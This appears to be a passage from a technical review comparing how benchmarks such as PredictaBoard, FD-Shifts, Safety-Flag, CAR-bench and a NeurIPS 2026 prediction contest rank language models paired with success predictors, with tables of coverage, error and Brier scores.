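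The question-by-question results will probably stay useful the longest, because anyone can train a new predictor on them and compare it with the 12 existing ones without running any language models.

### One tolerance or several

PredictaBoard ranks the pairs separately at each tolerance. A single ranking is easier to read, but its winner depends partly on which tolerance is chosen. The May version of GPT-4o with the l2 classifier comes first at 20%, the August version with the same classifier at 10%, and the August version with the l1 classifier at 5%.

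Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a ranking could use Pareto dominance instead. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If we apply this to the three tolerances, six of the nine pairs drop out, leaving the three winners just named, which all use GPT-4o. The method doesn't rank those three, which is reasonable because the best one depends on the user's limit.

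PredictaBoard also considers ranking by cost, but leaves it out because setting a cost for errors and rejections in each application would be too complicated for a standard benchmark.

AUARC gives one number without requiring a choice of tolerance. Here it mostly reflects accuracy, because GPT-4o would score 0.756 even with a useless predictor, higher than any pair in the table that uses an open model, including Tess with its best predictor.

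### Crediting the model or the predictor

The ranking alone doesn't show whether a pair did well because of its model or its predictor. The usual remedy is to hold one fixed and vary the other.

With the model fixed, differences in coverage come from the predictors. For the August GPT-4o with the OpenAI embeddings, changing only the classifier moves usable coverage at a 10% tolerance from 5.1% to 22.2%. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a much larger effect for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. At a 10% error rate, coverage was 0.9% when answers were ranked by average log-likelihood (how probable the model finds the answer's words) and 46.3% when the model checked its own answers. Self-checking did worse than the *summed* log-likelihood on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accepting 80% of the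 answers there gave an error of 39.5% with self-checking and 37.5% with the summed log-likelihood. These confidence scores all depend on the answer, so PredictaBoard wouldn't admit them.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) applies the same approach to both agents and reasoning questions. Dropping the 10% of runs with the lowest estimated confidence raised accuracy in all 36 combinations of test and model, by 4.8 points on average. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. A perfect predictor would have reached 0.805/0.9, or 89.4%, so nearly all the dropped runs were failures. At that coverage, a better predictor could hardly raise accuracy further, so larger gains would require a better model.

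Holding the predictor fixed is harder because PredictaBoard trains a new classifier for each model, so only the recipe stays the same. A recipe that suits one model may not suit another. The OpenAI embeddings, for example, worked best for the accurate models and worst for the weak ones. A ranking of models under one recipe therefore depends on which recipe the tester picks.

### Best pair or average pair

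A leaderboard can score each model by its best predictor or by its average over all predictors, and the two rules can produce different rankings. The next table applies both rules to the two GPT-4o versions at a 10% tolerance, using the three classifiers that use the OpenAI embeddings.

| Model | l2 | l1 | XGBoost | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 22.2% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 22.2% | 14.5% |
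| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 19.2% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The August version ranks higher by its best pair, and the May version ranks higher by its average. A user can choose the predictor, so the best pair is closer to what the user would get. The average includes predictors that nobody would use, and a single bad classifier can lower a good model's rank.

Ranking each model by its best pair favors models with more predictors, because each extra predictor is another chance of a lucky score. A model that 50 teams have worked on will look better than an equally good one that has only the 12 baseline predictors. The tester can deal with this by choosing each model's predictor on the validation questions and scoring only that pair on the test. The spread between a model's best and worst pairs is also worth reporting, because it shows how much the result depends on finding the right predictor.

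### Entries that win through accuracy alone

A highly accurate model can top a joint ranking even if its predictor barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, lets readers spot this by reporting each model's error rate on the half of the items it is most confident about, next to its error rate on a random half.

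| Model | Error on a random half | Error on the most confident half | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 9.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 13.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 13.2 |

A random half has about the same error rate as the whole test, so the first column of errors shows each model's accuracy. Sorting by the error on the most confident half gives the same order, except that Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B tie. The joint score therefore adds little to the accuracy ranking here, although every model's confidence helps predict which of its answers are right. Sorting by the reduction in error puts Mistral-7B first and Llama-3.1-8B second, but a model with many errors has more to remove, so that order isn't a fair ranking of the predictors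 either.

None of this is a flaw when ranking pairs, because the user of an accurate enough model really can accept more questions. *One Score, Two Decisions* shows that a good predictor can do little for an inaccurate model. On the paper's hardest cases, very rare diseases, language models put the right diagnosis first at most 5% of the time, so even with a perfect predictor, at most half of their most confident 10% of diagnoses could be right. A system that first retrieves likely matches from a database got 74–83% of its most confident 10% right, compared with 2–18% for language models alone.

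The tester should still show when accuracy has decided the result. The simplest way is to enter a constant predictor for every model, so that readers can see where the predictor made no difference. Some researchers also publish a separate grade for the confidence score. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit by Gu and Hopkins (2023), who propose measures such as refinement for this purpose. Refinement is the part of the Brier score left after removing calibration error.

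### Mixed tests and hindsight

Many rankings combine several datasets, and the tester can either rank all the questions together or rank them within each dataset and average the results. Ranking them together gives a predictor credit for recognising that one dataset is easier than another. This ability is useful to someone whose questions come from such a mixture, but not to someone who has only one kind.

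Ranking confidence across pooled datasets rather than within each one can change the order of the models. When Safety-Flag pools its datasets, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B both have an error of 8.4% on their most confident half. Ranking within each dataset instead gives an error of 7.4% for Gemma and 9.7% for Qwen.

A ranking is also less stable if the tester sets each cut-off on the questions being scored. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports coverage at a 5% error rate with cut-offs set on those questions and on separate data. On one dataset, the first method gave a coverage of 13% for Jev, the decision model that Brom also tested, and 12% for Kev-9B. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, Jev's coverage rose to 17% and Kev-9B's fell to 2%. Jev's error rate was then 5.8%, slightly above the 5% target, so its higher coverage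 isn't clearly a better result. For nearly every model, the upper limit on the error rate was above 5%, so the researchers treat the coverages as estimates.

### An older ranking for image classifiers

FD-Shifts, an image benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, is a precedent for the ranking rules for language models. It brought together confidence scores from four research fields that had each used their own tests, and evaluated each score together with its classifier.

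They scored them as pairs because some methods for getting a confidence score change how the classifier trains, so it makes different mistakes. As Ding and colleagues pointed out, such a method can make the classifier worse and still raise its AUROC. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC reveals the problem but leaves the reader to weigh one against the other. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC because it combines the two in a single number, a choice that Traub and colleagues later criticised.

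Their rules for assigning credit are stricter than PredictaBoard's. When testers compare confidence scores, they should keep the classifier's architecture and training the same, with a few exceptions, so that any difference comes from the confidence method. When they compare whole systems, which aim to prevent errors as well as detect them, they use the absolute AURC.

FD-Shifts also tests on more kinds of unfamiliar material than PredictaBoard, which has only BIG-Bench Hard. It includes medical and wildlife images from new sources, photographs corrupted in 15 ways at five levels of severity, and images of things the classifier was not trained to recognise. Every answer on that last kind is wrong, so Jaeger and colleagues leave out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images and score how well its confidence separates the new images from the familiar ones it got right.

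Softmax response, the simplest method in the comparison, performed best overall. Several of the more elaborate methods had looked better in their own fields' tests, which compared them with different sets of methods. This is a good reason to include simple baselines in any ranking of success predictors.

### Rankings from 2026

Unlike PredictaBoard, none of the 2026 rankings discussed here lets people enter a model together with a separate success predictor. The closest is a contest for predictors alone, described in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* by AIMS, a research lab at Stanford University. Contestants submit a program that receives a description of an AI system and a question, and returns the probability that the system answers correctly. The organisers choose the AI systems and count the same model with a different harness (the software that runs it as an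 agent) or reasoning setting as a different system.

The test questions come from benchmarks that the contestants haven't seen. For each system on each benchmark, the program sees the results of 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31 questions, and can choose which ones. The organisers compute a Brier score, where lower is better, at each step and combine the six with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

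The final evaluation uses the same systems and questions for every program, so differences in the systems' accuracy can't favour one program over another. But a program can do well without distinguishing one question from another. For a system that is right 80% of the time, always answering 0.8 instead of 0.5 lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. A program could make most of that gain by estimating the system's accuracy from a few results, but it would give the user no usable coverage at an error tolerance below 20%. The contest therefore tests how well a program predicts a system's accuracy on a new benchmark from little data, which is useful but different from finding the questions the system can be trusted with.

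This is the lab's second contest. The lab invited entries for the first from April, with the winners due in September (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*, 2026). The deadline for the second is 20 November 2026 (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*).

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on two agent benchmarks. Their reliability score deliberately excludes accuracy and averages three other qualities: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes in the task or its tools, and predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. They found that over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster.

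Their predictability measure isn't quite independent of raw accuracy, though they describe their measures that way. It inherits the Brier score's dependence on the base rate, so an agent that always states its own success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. Their separate AUROC measure would show that neither agent can tell its successes from its failures, but it doesn't count towards the overall score. As printed, the AUROC formula also gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always states the same confidence gets 0 instead of 0.5.

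CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* ranks agents without using confidence. Its main score is Pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in each of three runs. Among the organisers' baseline entries, GPT-5.2 has the highest single-run score, at 68%, but comes third on Pass^3 with 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 58%, although its single-run score is 67%. If GPT-5.2 had the same 68% chance on every task, it would pass all three runs on only 31% of them. Its actual 53% means its failures are concentrated on certain tasks. A success predictor can learn that kind of pattern, but Pass^3 doesn't measure whether anyone could identify those tasks in advance.

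Another approach is to screen models before ranking them. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) sorts models into valid, indeterminate and invalid according to how they state their confidence, then checks whether the valid ones become more accurate when they answer only their high-confidence questions. A screen like this could keep pairs with useless confidence scores off a leaderboard. The check uses the same models the screen was developed on, so the thresholds still need testing on new models.

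The model that always fails, paired with a predictor that always outputs 0, is a quick way to compare all these rules.

| Ranking | What competes | Main score | Result for the useless pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PredictaBoard* | A model and a predictor that doesn't see its output | Usable coverage at three tolerances | 0, the worst possible |
| Jaeger and colleagues | An image classifier and a confidence score | AURC | 1, the worst possible |
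| *Safety-Flag* | A content moderator and its own confidence | Error on the most confident half | 100%, the worst possible |
| *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* | A decision model and its own probabilities | Coverage at a 5% error rate | 0, the worst possible |
| CAR-bench | An agent | Share of tasks passed in all three runs | 0, the worst possible |
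| Rabanser and colleagues | An agent and its stated confidence | Average of consistency, robustness and predictability | 1 for predictability, the best possible |
| AIMS | A predictor | Brier score, averaged over six amounts of data | 0, the best possible |
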